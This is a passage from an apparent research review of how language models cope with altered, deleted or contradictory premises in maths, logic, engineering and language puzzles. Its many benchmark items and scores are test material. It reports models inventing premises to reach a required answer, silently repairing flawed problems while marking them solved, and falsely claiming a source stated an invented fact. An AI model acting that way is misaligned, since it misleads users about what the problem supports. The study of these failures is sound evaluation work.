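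They also counted the wrong answers that were identical to the correct answer to the original problem, which requires no judgement. On the hard variants, 9 of o1-mini's 60 errors and 14 of GPT-4o's 169 matched the original answer. On the simple variants, none of o1-mini's 14 errors and 4 of GPT-4o's 106 did. Old answers were more common among the errors on hard variants, but they still made up a small share. The count misses many patches, because applying an old method to a new problem often gives a new wrong answer.

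A model can solve an altered problem correctly and still give the kind of answer the original required. One problem given to o1-mini originally asked for all integers that satisfy an equation. The hard variant changed the equation and asked only for the smallest such integer. In 5 of 20 attempts, o1-mini failed because it listed all the solutions instead of giving only the smallest, 10.

Showing the models the original problem with its solution helped a great deal on simple variants and less on hard ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 58.4% to 83.2% on the simple variants and from 38.7% to 49.5% on the hard ones. On the hard variants, o1-mini solved 24 problems it had missed without the example and missed 24 it had solved. Huang and colleagues attribute the losses to the misleading example, though a model that answers the same problems twice will also gain some and lose some. With an unrelated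 solved problem instead, o1-mini scored 76.0%, compared with 78.5% with the original, so the original solution did no more harm overall than another worked example.

These models date from 2024, and the leading models of late 2026 are far better at mathematics. More recent scores on altered problems come mostly from open-weight models. *GSM-Plus-BN* (2026) alters school mathematics problems in Bangla. On reworded problems, GPT-OSS-120B scored 89.8% and Llama 4 Scout 87.4%, and the best models also scored above 85% when only the numbers changed. Most models scored below 80% when the edit added another operation. The extra step lengthens the problem as well as changing it, so here too the lower scores may partly reflect difficulty.

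### Stating a fact and then changing it

*RE-IMAGINE* (Xu, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025) sorts problems into three levels. Level 1 is the original problem. Level 2 edits the text directly, for example by changing the numbers or adding an irrelevant fact. Level 3 keeps the original text and appends a statement that revises it, so the model has to work out which earlier facts the new statement replaces.

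The researchers translate each problem into a short program, alter the program, and run it to get the new answer. GPT-4o describes the alteration in words and, as a check, turns the altered problem back into a program, which must give the same answer. One example is a GSM8K problem about a woman who sells the eggs left over from breakfast and baking. The table shows five of their alterations applied to this problem, with wording and altered values invented for illustration.

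| Alteration | Level | Problem | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 16 eggs, 3 eaten, 4 baked, the rest sold at $2 each | $18 |
| New values | 2 | 20 eggs, 5 eaten, 3 baked, the rest sold at $3 each | $36 |
| Irrelevant fact | 2 | She also owns twice as many cups as the eggs she eats | $18 |
| Changed value | 3 | Suppose she had baked with 6 eggs instead | $14 |
| New dependence | 3 | Suppose she also gave 1 egg to a neighbour before selling | $16 |
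| New condition | 3 | Suppose she bakes nothing if she eats more than 2 eggs | $26 |

The changed value is the most informative of these. A tester can write 6 into the original text, which is a Level 2 edit, or keep the 4 and add a sentence that changes it to 6. In both versions, 16 − 3 − 6 leaves 7 eggs, which sell for $14. Only the second version requires the model to discard a fact it has already read, so a lower score on that version suggests trouble with revision rather than arithmetic. The new condition changes the problem more, because it makes the number of eggs baked depend on the number eaten, which was not the case in the original.

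Accuracy fell in all the GPT, Llama and Phi models the researchers tested, and it fell furthest at Level 3. Lawrence reports in *A Ladder of Reasoning* that models did much worse on Level 3 problems that take two steps than on original problems that take six, so the length of the calculation can't explain the fall. Awkward or ambiguous wording in the extra sentence might explain it, so Xu and colleagues also reviewed 50 examples of each alteration by hand. They also tested short programs, which don't need to be translated into words, making each alteration in both a Level 2 and a Level 3 form. Accuracy fell on these too.

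### Why the test needs a paraphrase control

Harmless rewording can change a model's answers, so mathematics problems need a paraphrase control, as Nakamura's logic puzzles did. In the table below, two invented models each answer the same 100 problems four times.

| Answers that differ from the first attempt | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompt again | 3 | 30 |
| Paraphrased prompt | 5 | 38 |
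| Prompt with an altered premise | 40 | 40 |
| **Altered premise minus paraphrase** | **35** | **2** |

The models each change 40 answers when the premise is altered, so that test alone does not distinguish them. Model E changes almost as many when the problem is only paraphrased, and the difference of 2 in 100 is well within chance. Most of its changes happen even when the prompt is repeated word for word, so its answers are mostly unstable from run to run rather than sensitive to wording.

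A control edit, which leaves the premise intact, works best if it changes the text about as much as the premise edit does. If the control adds one space and the premise edit rewrites a paragraph, the tester will underestimate the effect of wording. Even a good control only shows that the premise affected the answers, so the tester still has to check that the new answers are right.

Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Structure*, built this subtraction into their measure. They call the content that determines a question's answer its deep structure and the wording its surface structure. Changing the deep structure always changes some of the wording too, so they compared two edits of similar size, one that changed both and one that changed only the wording. In "What is 50 times 20?", blanking out "50" leaves no definite answer, while blanking out "is" leaves the answer at 1000.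 For questions without such obvious key words, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet make two light rewrites, one that changed the answer and one that didn't.

They applied the edits only to questions the model had already answered correctly, and estimated the effect of deep structure as

effect = (share of answers that change after a deep edit) − (share that change after a surface edit)

The result lies between −1 and 1. A model that always changed its answer after deep edits and never after surface edits would score 1.

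In a first experiment with blanked-out words, accuracy fell slightly after surface edits and much further after deep ones. Llama 3 8B kept 81% of its correct answers after surface edits and 53% after deep edits, while the larger Llama 3 70B kept 89% and 6%. The fall after deep edits means that the model stopped giving the old answer, as it should once the 50 has gone. In MATH-Perturb, by contrast, a fall after a hard edit means that the model failed to find the new answer. By the formula, the effect is 0.47 − 0.19 = 0.28 for the smaller model and 0.94 − 0.11 = 0.83 for the larger.

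Across 12 models and five tasks, two of them mathematical, the effect was mostly positive and grew with accuracy. Closed models such as GPT-4o depended more on deep structure, while open models were more sensitive to surface structure, though less so as they got larger. Llama 3 8B showed a negative effect on a task about whether one sentence implies another, until the researchers trained the model further on that task.

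Like a low inertia rate in *DeltaLogic*, a high score shows only that the model dropped its old answer. Once the 50 is removed, a model that answers 700 scores as well as one that points out that a number is missing. Han and colleagues used a Llama model with random weights as a baseline, and it scored zero. But that model had answered nothing correctly in the first place, so it can't show whether nonsense would earn a good score.

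The effect also tracked ordinary accuracy closely, so it might add little information beyond accuracy. To test this, the researchers trained Llama 3 to spot toxic comments, using data in which mentions of social groups often went with the toxic label. As they strengthened that link, accuracy stayed high on comments that fitted the pattern, but the estimated effect of deep structure fell.

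## Deleting a rule from a logical argument

An edit that breaks the method for a mathematics problem often makes the problem harder as well. Deleting a rule from a logic puzzle makes the puzzle shorter, and a simple program can work out exactly which conclusions survive. Take an invented puzzle with one fact, that Sam sings in a choir, and four rules:

1. Choir members rehearse on Mondays.
2. People who rehearse on Mondays have a key to the hall.
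3. People with a key to the hall are on the safety list.
4. Choir members have a key to the hall.

The table shows what still follows about Sam after each deletion.

| Rule deleted | Rehearses on Mondays | Has a key | Is on the safety list |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | follows | follows | follows |
| Rule 1 | undetermined | follows | follows |
| Rule 2 | follows | follows | follows |
| Rule 3 | follows | follows | undetermined |
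| Rule 4 | follows | follows | follows |
| Rules 2 and 4 | follows | undetermined | undetermined |

Rule 3 is essential to the conclusion that Sam is on the safety list, and rule 4 is redundant because rules 1 and 2 also give Sam a key. Whether a rule is redundant depends on the conclusion and on the other rules. For example, rule 1 is redundant for the safety list but essential for the Monday rehearsals. Rules 2 and 4 are each redundant, but if both are deleted, the remaining rules no longer show that Sam has a key.

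### "Does not follow" and "is false"

Deleting rule 3 removes the only reason to think that Sam is on the safety list, but gives no reason to think that Sam isn't. Sam might be on it as a first-aider.

In ordinary logic, deleting a rule from a consistent set either leaves a proved conclusion proved or makes it undetermined, but cannot make it false. Suppose the original four rules proved that Sam is on the list, and the remaining three proved that Sam is not. The original four include those three, so they would have proved both and contradicted each other. A deletion can make a conclusion false only if the prompt counts whatever is unproved as false.

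Models do confuse the two. *Error Taxonomy-Guided Prompt Optimization* (2026), which sorts models' mistakes in order to write better prompts, lists this confusion first among its warnings for logic problems. Some newer models instead tend to answer "unknown". *QMFOL* (2026), a test whose answers are true, false or unknown, found this tendency to be strong, especially in GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off, and attributes many of these errors to unfinished reasoning. An answer of "unknown" can therefore mean that a model has recognised that the premises leave the question open, or only that it stopped reasoning before reaching an answer. In an example from *Coherence Under Commitment* (2026), the premises that some students study every night and that Maria is a student do leave open whether Maria studies every night. The small model Qwen2.5-3B handles such cases well only because it abstains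 indiscriminately.

The same habit could partly explain Park and colleagues' results when they withdrew premises from FOLIO, a set of logic problems whose answers are true, false or uncertain. The ten models they tested were right 81.3% of the time when the answer should change and 30.9% when it should stay the same. By the argument above, the changed answer has to be "uncertain", so a model that answered "uncertain" after every withdrawal would do very well on the cases that change. Telling five of the models to review the remaining evidence raised accuracy on the unchanged cases by only 3.2 percentage points on average across four datasets. Training them on such withdrawals helped much more, though mostly on the kind of problem they had trained on.

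### Four changes to one set of rules

Bao, Fu and Witbrock released *Conflict-Aware Fusion* in December 2025 and have revised it since. It applies four kinds of change to a set of six rules about Anne, who is green or blue. Either colour makes her cold. Cold people are rough, rough people are young, and young people are nice. The remaining rule, that young people are cold, adds nothing new. The model has to judge separately whether Anne is cold, rough, young and nice, and all four are true.

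The researchers deleted the redundant rule in one version and an essential rule in another. In the third, they added the fact that Anne is "not cold or not nice", which contradicts what the rules imply. In the fourth, they rewrote rules in equivalent forms, so that "if someone is cold then they are rough" might become "if someone is not rough then they are not cold". They tested three small models: BERT, a 2018 model that classifies text, and Qwen2 and TinyLlama, which write text. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

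| Change to the rules | BERT | Qwen2 | TinyLlama |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Redundant rule deleted | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Essential rule deleted | 29.5 | 25 | 25 |
| Contradiction added | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One kind of equivalent rewrite (six tried) | 99–100 | 95–100 | 100 |
| Two to five kinds combined | 100 | 64.5 | 99 |

Bao, Fu and Witbrock call this failure logic inertia, meaning that a model keeps following a learned chain of inference even when the premises are incomplete or contradictory. Their main evidence is the fall from 100% to 0% under contradiction. Guessing would score about 50% on true-or-false questions, so 0% means the models consistently answered "true".

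A simpler explanation is also possible, because a model that answered "true" to everything would get almost the same scores. It would score 100% on the original rules, after the redundant deletion and after every rewrite. It would score 0% after the contradiction, because every statement is then false in the answer key. If the essential deletion removed the rule that cold people are rough, only "Anne is cold" would still follow, and the model would score 25%, exactly as Qwen2 and TinyLlama did. Qwen2's errors on the combined rewrites show that it didn't always answer "true". Even so, we can't tell from these scores whether the models followed the chain too far or hardly used the rules at all. Adding statements that no rule supports, such as "Anne is quiet", would help to distinguish between these possibilities.

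The answer key for the contradiction is also debatable, since in classical logic contradictory premises prove every statement. Bao, Fu and Witbrock chose a cautious convention in which reasoning stops at a contradiction and every answer becomes "false". A model can't infer this convention from the rules, though it may be a sensible policy for a deployed system. The true-or-false format also doesn't let a model point out the conflict.

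On the contradiction questions, GPT-4o scored 56.0% and a Gemma model 43.9%. A model that never changed its answers would score 0%, and one that always answered "false" would score 100%. Both scores are close to chance, so GPT-4o neither always ignored the contradiction nor reliably acted on it.

The researchers also trained models to check the premises before drawing conclusions. In the early version of the study, their best method raised the score to 100% on contradictions but only to 73.5% on essential deletions. One likely reason is that a contradiction puts two clashing statements in the prompt, while a deletion only leaves a rule out. Another method scored 59.3% on essential deletions by answering "false" to nearly everything, which cut its score on the original rules to 26.3%. This failure resembles that of the invented Model C, which rejected all of Euclid.

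An example in the study's early version merges two rules into one equivalent rule, and a conclusion changes. The early version attributes the change to the way the rules interact, but the latest version explains that the example also deletes another rule, and that this deletion caused the change. The latest version also tries checking answers with Lean, a program that verifies proofs. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows, but after a deletion it can't confirm "false", because the remaining rules don't refute the conclusion. Bao, Fu and Witbrock therefore suggest using Lean only for "true" answers and, for "false" answers, a program that applies the rules until nothing new follows. Their comparison of training methods needs some caution, because the latest version gives contradiction scores of both 0% and 97.2% for what appears to be the same method, with identical scores on the other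 two tests.

### From small models to large ones

The failures of these small models are weak evidence about larger ones, because a small model trained on a narrow set of puzzles can learn a habit that works only on those puzzles. A general model may have different weaknesses, as GPT-4o's score suggests.

*Not What You Meant* (Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence by testing whether models can follow a stated reading of the word "not". Suppose Ann attends a meeting if Ben doesn't, and Ben attends if Ann doesn't. The rules don't settle which of them attends. Under a reading with three truth values, "Ann attends" is undefined. It is true under a reading that accepts whatever holds in at least one consistent scenario, but not under one that accepts only what holds in every consistent scenario.

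The researchers generated 120 sets of rules, many with loops of this kind, and used logic software to compute the right answers under four readings. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol got every answer right when the prompt stated the reading. The older o4-mini was nearly perfect on three readings but scored 81% on the fourth, which has three truth values. It correctly identified the loop as undefined, but then treated "undefined" as "false" instead of carrying it through to the conclusion. Three open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters scored between 31% and 74%, depending on the model and the reading. They also changed their answers more than half the time when the rules were reordered, even though the logic stayed the same.

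This result shows that the strongest models can distinguish "false" from "undetermined" over long chains of rules, so their failure to do so elsewhere would need another explanation. However, the models were given the convention, and this was not a deletion test. Success in formal logic also may not carry over to other material, since *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) found that leading models almost never abstained when a language puzzle lacked an example they needed.

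### Checking each step of the reasoning

A model can also patch its argument and still give the correct final answer. If a tester deletes rule 1 from the choir puzzle and asks whether Sam is on the safety list, the answer is still yes, because rule 4 gives Sam a key. But a model might write that Sam rehearses on Mondays, therefore has a key, and so is on the list. The first step of that argument uses the deleted rule, but a tester who marks only the final answer would count it as a success.

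Nakamura's interventional grounding audit, which replaces a premise's key term with an invented word, checks individual steps in the model's reasoning. The model writes out its reasoning for the original puzzle, the altered one and the reworded control. A program then converts each step's conclusion to a standard form, so that small differences in phrasing don't count, and compares the runs.

Suppose the premises are "Rex is a bunpus" and "Every bunpus is a belnus". At one step, the model should conclude that Rex is a belnus. If "belnus" becomes "zqbelnus" throughout the puzzle, the model should now conclude at that step that Rex is a zqbelnus. If it still calls Rex a belnus, the step doesn't depend on the premise that was supposed to support it.

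Nakamura ran the audit on GPT-4o with 50 ProntoQA problems, each needing three to five steps. GPT-4o solved all 50. Because ProntoQA supplies the proofs, he could compare the dependencies that the audit found with the correct ones. The audit found 150 correct links between a step and a premise, missed 33 and reported 39 that the proofs don't contain. The F1 score combines both kinds of error:

F1 = (2 × 150) / (2 × 150 + 33 + 39) = 0.806

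A perfect audit would score 1. The score measures how well the audit recovers the known proofs, not how well GPT-4o reasons. A rival method that runs the model five times and checks whether its steps agree scored 0.343, largely because agreement can't show which premise a step needs. Comparing the raw text of the steps before and after replacing a premise scored 0.787, so most of the benefit comes from changing the premise. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose reasoning followed a very regular pattern, the audit scored 0.872 and the raw comparison 0.874.

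Almost all the false links arose because GPT-4o's output varied slightly between runs. The audit missed links because it replaces a word everywhere, which can leave the conclusion unchanged even when a step needs the premise being tested. For example, to test whether the step about Rex depends on "Rex is a bunpus", the audit changes the premises to "Rex is a zqbunpus" and "Every zqbunpus is a belnus". Rex is still a belnus, so the audit wrongly reports that the step doesn't depend on the premise.

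This blind spot accounts for Nakamura's report that 66% of the correctly solved problems contain a step that is insensitive to a premise it needs, which he calls "right answer, wrong reasoning". Every case involves a premise like "Rex is a bunpus". An earlier version of the study put the figure at 28% and included two cases of a different kind, but those two cases disappeared once Nakamura corrected errors in how his program replaced terms and matched steps. On Claude Sonnet 4.5 the figure is 49 problems out of 50. None of these figures shows that a model reached a right answer by faulty reasoning.

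Changing the term in only one premise works better for these cases. If Rex is a zqbunpus but the rule still concerns bunpuses, it no longer follows that Rex is a belnus. This effectively removes the link between the premises, and a model that still calls Rex a belnus has kept a conclusion that depended on it. Later steps then change as well, so Nakamura added a filter to separate direct dependence from indirect effects. Using both kinds of replacement with the filter raised the F1 score to 0.819.

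The audit works best on puzzles with short, regular steps. Even on these, the program could not interpret about a tenth of the comparisons. The audit also examines only the reasoning that the model writes down, which may differ from the process that produced the answer.

### Proofs with missing axioms

Real reference works are a harder setting for deleting rules than puzzles about bunpuses. *Large Language Model for OWL Proofs* (Yang, Chen and Sattler, 2026) uses the Web Ontology Language (OWL), a format for definitions that a computer can draw conclusions from. Much of its material comes from SNOMED CT, a medical vocabulary with more than 350,000 axioms. A typical conclusion is that one medical concept is a special case of another.

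For each conclusion, the researchers found the smallest set of axioms that proves it and mixed in others with similar meanings. They then removed one to four of the necessary axioms. The added axioms were not part of any proof of the conclusion, so they offered no alternative route like the one rule 4 provides in the choir puzzle. The researchers wrote the axioms in English and asked o4-mini whether the premises were sufficient.

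The model scored an F1 of about 0.93, whether one axiom was missing or four. Half the axiom sets were complete, so answering "sufficient" every time would have scored about 0.67. However, the question told the model to look for a gap, and it might not have noticed one if it had only been asked to prove the conclusion.

The researchers also asked o4-mini to pick out the remaining axioms that belonged to the original proof. They scored each answer by dividing the number of axioms it shared with the correct set by the total number of different axioms in the two sets. If the correct set is axioms 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the model picks 1, 2 and 5, the score is 2/5. These scores fell by up to 38% as more axioms were removed. The model could still tell that the proof was incomplete, but it was worse at identifying the parts that remained. Badly formatted answers also lower the score and may explain some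 of the fall. The task also becomes harder, because each missing axiom removes a clue to how the others fit together.

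## Problems made unsolvable by a missing or contradictory fact

The question about medical axioms included a warning that something might be missing. People rarely include one when they ask a model to solve a problem, because they usually believe the problem is sound. If a necessary fact is missing or two stated facts conflict, the model should say that the problem can't be solved as stated, even if nobody asked it to check.

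Suppose that, in a problem, Maya cycles 30 km in two hours at a steady 20 km/h, and the model has to work out how far she had gone after one hour. The distance and time imply a speed of 15 km/h, which conflicts with the stated speed. A model that misses the conflict might halve the distance and answer 15 km. A model that detects the conflict but silently drops the stated speed gives the same answer. A model that reports the conflict may add that the answer is 15 km if the distance and time are right and 20 km if the speed is right.

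The unnoticed conflict and the silent repair give the same answer, so a tester has to read the model's reasoning to tell them apart. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) used another language model to read the reasoning on problems with missing facts. After reinforcement learning on such problems, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking recognised the gap in 77.8% of them but declined to answer only 63.6%. For a smaller DeepSeek model, the figures were 64.7% and 52.7%. The models therefore noticed the gap and answered anyway in at least 12% to 14% of the problems. Gu and colleagues largely fixed this by training the models to decide whether a problem is answerable before they start solving it.

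Some wrong answers to unanswerable questions point out the difficulty. In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026), the share that did so ranged from 42.2% for Phi to 69.7% for Claude.

### Thirty engineering problems and their impossible twins

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem*, wrote 30 mechanics problems in two versions each. One version is solvable. The other changes a single number or statement so that the situation it describes cannot exist. There are five kinds of flaw, with six pairs of each:

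- a load greater than the beam can carry
- a gauge reading that contradicts the way a beam must move
- a curved strip that is supposed to snap through but is too shallow to do so
- a disk spinning faster than the speed at which it would burst
- a disk that supposedly still grips its shaft after a test that has loosened it

Two independent methods had to agree to within one part in a million on every numerical answer. For the first three kinds, a separate structural engineering program also confirmed that the flawed version was impossible.

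The solvable version tests whether a model can do the mechanics, since a model that can't might miss the flaw for that reason alone. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 25 of the solvable versions but rejected only 5 of the impossible versions of those 25 problems, so lack of skill doesn't explain most of its misses.

The researchers tested 14 models in late September and early October 2026. The prompt included no warning that a problem might be flawed. Each reply had to end with a machine-readable block containing the numerical answers and a status of "solved" or "cannot solve". The researchers counted a reply as a rejection if its status was "cannot solve" or a required answer was missing.

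Two AI raters then read the missed replies without knowing which model had written them, and a third settled their disagreements. They recorded whether each reply stated the flaw. They labelled a reply that did as a repair if its answers fitted a corrected problem, and as a continuation if its answers were for the impossible situation. The two raters agreed on 25 of the 26 replies they sorted this way, and Yang and Wang also compared the numbers in the replies with the answers to the corrected problems. No human expert checked the labels, and all three raters were among the models tested.

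The table gives the results for nine models, out of 30 pairs. Fable, Opus and Sonnet are Claude models made by Anthropic.

| Model | Solvable versions solved | Impossible versions rejected | Flaw stated, corrected problem answered | Flaw stated, impossible problem answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Opus 5.5 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 28 | 28 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 18 | 28 | 0 | 0 |
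| Fable 5.1 | 30 | 27 | 3 | 0 |
| Opus 5 | 29 | 23 | 6 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Opus 4.8 | 25 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Sonnet 5 | 16 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 together failed to reject 12 impossible problems. All 12 replies stated the flaw, and 11 answered a corrected problem. Across all 14 models, 131 of the 420 replies failed to reject the impossible version. Only 26 of those 131 stated the flaw; 17 answered a corrected problem, and 9 gave numbers for a situation that can't exist.

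The other misses had several causes. On 14 of the 30 problems, Sonnet 5 ran a calculation that should have revealed the flaw but then drew the wrong conclusion. The smaller Haiku 4.5 neither checked nor mentioned the flaw on 21. A high rejection count can also mislead. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b rejected 10 impossible problems but also 14 solvable ones, each time because the calculation was too hard to do by hand.

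### The beam and the gauge

In one problem, a beam 7.8 m long lies on a bed that can push it up but can't pull it down. A load of 130 kN presses on it 3.7 m from the left end, and another of 510 kN presses 6.2 m from that end. The model has to work out, among other things, which end lifts off the bed and how far it rises.

A rough check is enough to show which end lifts. The combined load of 640 kN acts at

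(130 × 3.7 + 510 × 6.2) / 640 ≈ 5.69 m

from the left end, which is 1.79 m to the right of the middle. A rigid beam stays in full contact with such a bed only if this distance is at most a sixth of the beam's length, here 1.3 m. The left end must therefore rise. The full solution, which also lets the beam bend, has the left 2.15 m of the beam off the bed and the end 3.49 mm up.

In the solvable version, a gauge at the left end shows the same 3.49 mm of upward movement. In the impossible version, it shows 2.84 mm of downward movement, and everything else stays the same.

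GPT-6-Astra calculated an uplift of about 3.49 mm, pointed out that the gauge reading contradicted it, and answered "cannot solve". Fable 5.1 pointed out the same conflict but disregarded the gauge reading, gave the lift-off solution and marked the problem "solved". Sonnet 5 took the reading as confirmation that the end had stayed down. Haiku 4.5 used 2.84 mm as the movement of the end and based its answer on that figure.

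Eight of the 11 repairs by the three recent models set aside a gauge reading in this way. This is a natural choice because the loads, the beam and the bed determine the answer without the gauge, but the contradiction doesn't show which fact is wrong. On a real site, the gauge would be the only direct evidence of what the beam did. If the reading was correct, one of the loads or the description of the bed must be wrong, and the lift-off solution would not describe the real beam. The model also has less information than when a user corrects a fact partway through a task, because the user's correction identifies the fact to drop.

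Two of the other repairs replaced an impossible load with the largest load the beam could carry, and one treated the supposedly tight disk as loose. In the twelfth missed reply, Opus 5 noted that the load would collapse the beam, but still calculated the bending moment that would remain after the beam had carried it.

All 11 of these replies mentioned the flaw, so an engineer who read the whole reply would find it. Six mentioned it in both the data block and the text above, and five only in the text. Software that read only the status would treat all 11 problems as solved.

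### Giving the model a way to report a flaw

A model might mark a flawed problem "solved" because it has no better way to report what it found. Yang and Wang tested this by replacing the option "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asking for the type of defect and a reason. They didn't tell the models to check for flaws. They also reran the ordinary prompt for comparison.

| Model | Impossible versions rejected, ordinary → "flawed" offered | Solvable versions solved, ordinary → "flawed" offered |
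|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 (30 pairs) | 12 → 30 | 28 → 30 |
| Opus 4.8 (30 pairs) | 9 → 30 | 24 → 19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 (30 pairs) | 27 → 30 | 29 → 25 |
| Sonnet 5 (16 pairs) | 0 → 15 | 11 → 7 |

The new option eliminated almost all the misses, but three of the models then solved fewer of the solvable problems. The option probably did more than change how the models reported flaws. In most of its earlier misses, Opus 4.8 had not mentioned the flaw, so being asked for a defect type seems to have prompted it to look for one.

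An explicit warning had a similar effect. On nine of the pairs, five Claude models together rejected 18 of 45 impossible problems under the ordinary prompt. They rejected 43 when told to check for flaws, 43 when only offered the "flawed" status, and 44 when given both. The full warning also caused five of the 14 models to reject more of the solvable problems. GPT-5.5 had already rejected all nine impossible versions without the warning, and adding it reduced the number of pairs on which the model got both versions right from 7 to 4.

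Opus 5's results also varied under the ordinary prompt. It rejected 23, 26 and 29 impossible problems in its first three runs but only 12 in the new one, although its success on the solvable versions hardly changed. Yang and Wang couldn't tell whether Anthropic had changed the model in between or whether its answers vary this much anyway. A single run is therefore weak evidence of how often a model rejects flawed problems.

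GPT-6-Astra and GPT-5.6-Sol both rejected all 30 of the harder flawed problems. In a separate set of 20 standard textbook problems with flaws such as missing data, GPT-6-Astra rejected 16 and GPT-5.6-Sol only 13. The two sets had different kinds of flaws, so a perfect score on one kind may not carry over to another. For the same reason, the comparison doesn't show that models are more likely to miss flaws in easier problems.

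### Removing one example from a language puzzle

A model has to work out which facts it needs before it can detect that one is missing. *Load-Bearing Context* tests this ability with 53 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad, a contest for school students. In each puzzle, the solver sees some phrases in an unfamiliar language with their translations and has to translate new ones. The examples are supposed to contain everything the solver needs.

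To find the example that matters most, the researchers gave each example *j* a Question Damage Score:

*D*(*j*) = number of questions whose text or official answer contains a word found only in example *j*

The researchers then deleted the example with the highest score. In 46 of the puzzles, at least one example scored above zero. In the other seven, every word that a question needed appeared in at least two examples. For comparison, they also made a version of each puzzle with one randomly chosen example deleted. That example was often redundant.

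Earlier tests deleted all the examples at once. The model could then answer correctly only from prior knowledge or by guessing, and the best response was to decline every question. Deleting one example leaves most questions answerable, so the model should decline only the questions that needed that example and answer the rest. This resembles a test that lists the consequences that depend on a removed assumption separately from those that don't.

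In a puzzle about Pali, an ancient Indian language, the third of six examples is "samano tathāgato hoti", which means "The philosopher is enlightened". It is the only example with the word "hoti", meaning "is". According to the study, deleting this example makes two questions unanswerable. One asks for the meaning of "rājo gāmassa devo hoti", and the other for the Pali translation of "The meaning of the world is god".

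But "hoti" still appears in the first question. The puzzle supplies the words for king, village and god, so a solver can guess that the sentence means "The king is the god of the village" and then use "hoti" in the other answer. The score doesn't reflect this because it depends only on whether the word appears in the other examples. It also counts each form of a word as a separate word. Translating "The philosopher sits down" requires "samano", which occurs only in the deleted example. However, the fourth example has "samane", meaning "philosophers", and other examples show that a singular subject ends in "-o", so a solver can still work out "samano". A high score therefore identifies an example worth deleting, but doesn't prove that deleting it makes any question unanswerable.

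The researchers told three models to write "N/A" for any question they couldn't answer from the puzzle. The table counts the puzzles on which a model abstained after a deletion but not on the original.

| Model | After random deletion | After targeted deletion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 53 | 0 of 53 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 of 53 | 2 of 53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 53 | 11 of 53 |

Claude abstained about as often after random deletions as after targeted ones, so its abstentions were not a response to the loss of important words. This may be partly because the missing words could sometimes be recovered, as in the Pali puzzle. The models may also have remembered some answers, because the puzzles are public. With no examples at all, they still got 15% to 27% of the answers exactly right. The counts record puzzles rather than questions, so they could also miss cases where a model correctly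 declined only the damaged question.

Reluctance to abstain probably contributed too. When the researchers showed Gemini the original puzzle with its answers and asked whether those answers were still valid, it judged 34 of the 53 targeted versions unsolvable. That is far more than its two abstentions, although finding a gap is easier with the original for comparison. On 21 of the puzzles, Gemini scored at least as well after a deletion that it judged made them unsolvable. Its score on a Cherokee puzzle rose from 70% to 90%, though it tried each version only once, so some of the change could be chance.

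### Premises invented to reach an answer

Models can also fill a gap by working backwards from the answer they are supposed to reach. Meadows, James and Freitas (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of Fine-grained LLM-based Physics Inference via Premise Removal Interventions*, gave models the premises and final equation of a physics derivation and asked for the steps in between. They then removed one or two of the premises. A simple prompt that they use to explain the method gives two premises:

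*q*(*a*) = e^*a* and *G*(*a*) = −e^*a* + d*q*/d*a*

and asks the model to derive e^*G*(*a*) = 1. The derivative of *q* is e^*a*, so *G* is 0 and the result follows. Without the second premise, nothing in the prompt says what *G* is. A model can still reach the goal by declaring that *G* is 0, but it has then taken the premise from the conclusion.

GPT-4 often worked backwards like this, in one case defining a quantum state as the number 1 so that the last line would come out right. Its derivations also matched the reference versions less closely as Meadows and colleagues removed premises, and the second removal reduced the match more than the first. They wanted the models to recall the missing premise or find another route, as a physicist often could, and were not testing whether the models would abstain.

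A user can also supply the missing premise, whether or not it is true. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (Madiraju, 2026) added unsupported statements to the questions in school maths problems. In one problem that mentions no prices, the question began "Given that Jones was born in Ohio" and asked for the total in dollars. The model replied that the problem gave no financial information. When the question instead began "Given that Jones sells each of them for $3", the model multiplied 14 by 3 and answered 42. Across four small models, the share of replies that pointed out the missing information was 8 to 30 percentage points lower when the added statement was usable.

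### When a repair helps

Answering 42 may be what the user wants. As Madiraju points out, people ordinarily accept a premise the other person supplies, and the models had no instruction to rely only on the original problem. The same habit is risky when the premise comes from a retrieved document or another AI agent, neither of which has authority over what is true. In a related test, some models wrote that the source passage stated the invented fact, which is false under any reading of the question.

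Repairing an obvious slip without comment can also be helpful. If someone asks for the average of 12, 15 and "1O", typed with a letter O, the model should read it as 10 and give the answer, because there is only one plausible correction and asking about it would waste the user's time. But a request to book a room for "Friday the 8th", when the 8th is a Saturday, has two plausible corrections. If the model picks one without saying so, it could book the wrong day, and the user might not find out until too late. The gauge reading is more like the date than the typing error, and it is harder to handle because the stated fact might be true.

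There are useful responses between a silent repair and a refusal. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, trained models with a different reward for each response to a missing fact:

| Response to "What do 5 pens cost?" when the price is missing | Reward |
|---|---|
| Asks for the price of a pen | 1.0 |
| Answers 5*p*, where *p* is the price of a pen | 0.6 |
| Says that the question can't be answered | 0.3 |
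| Assumes a price of $2, says so, and answers $10 | −0.3 |
| Answers $10 without explanation | −1.0 |

The pens are an invented example, but the rewards are those used in the study. On a benchmark of 274 problems with missing facts, training only on solvable problems lowered the score of the small model Qwen3-8B from 22.8 to 8.7. Starting from the same model, training with these rewards raised the score from 22.8 to 51.7, slightly above the 48.7 it reached when trained simply to say that it didn't know. The benchmark scores the same kinds of response that the training rewarded, so some of the gain is unsurprising.

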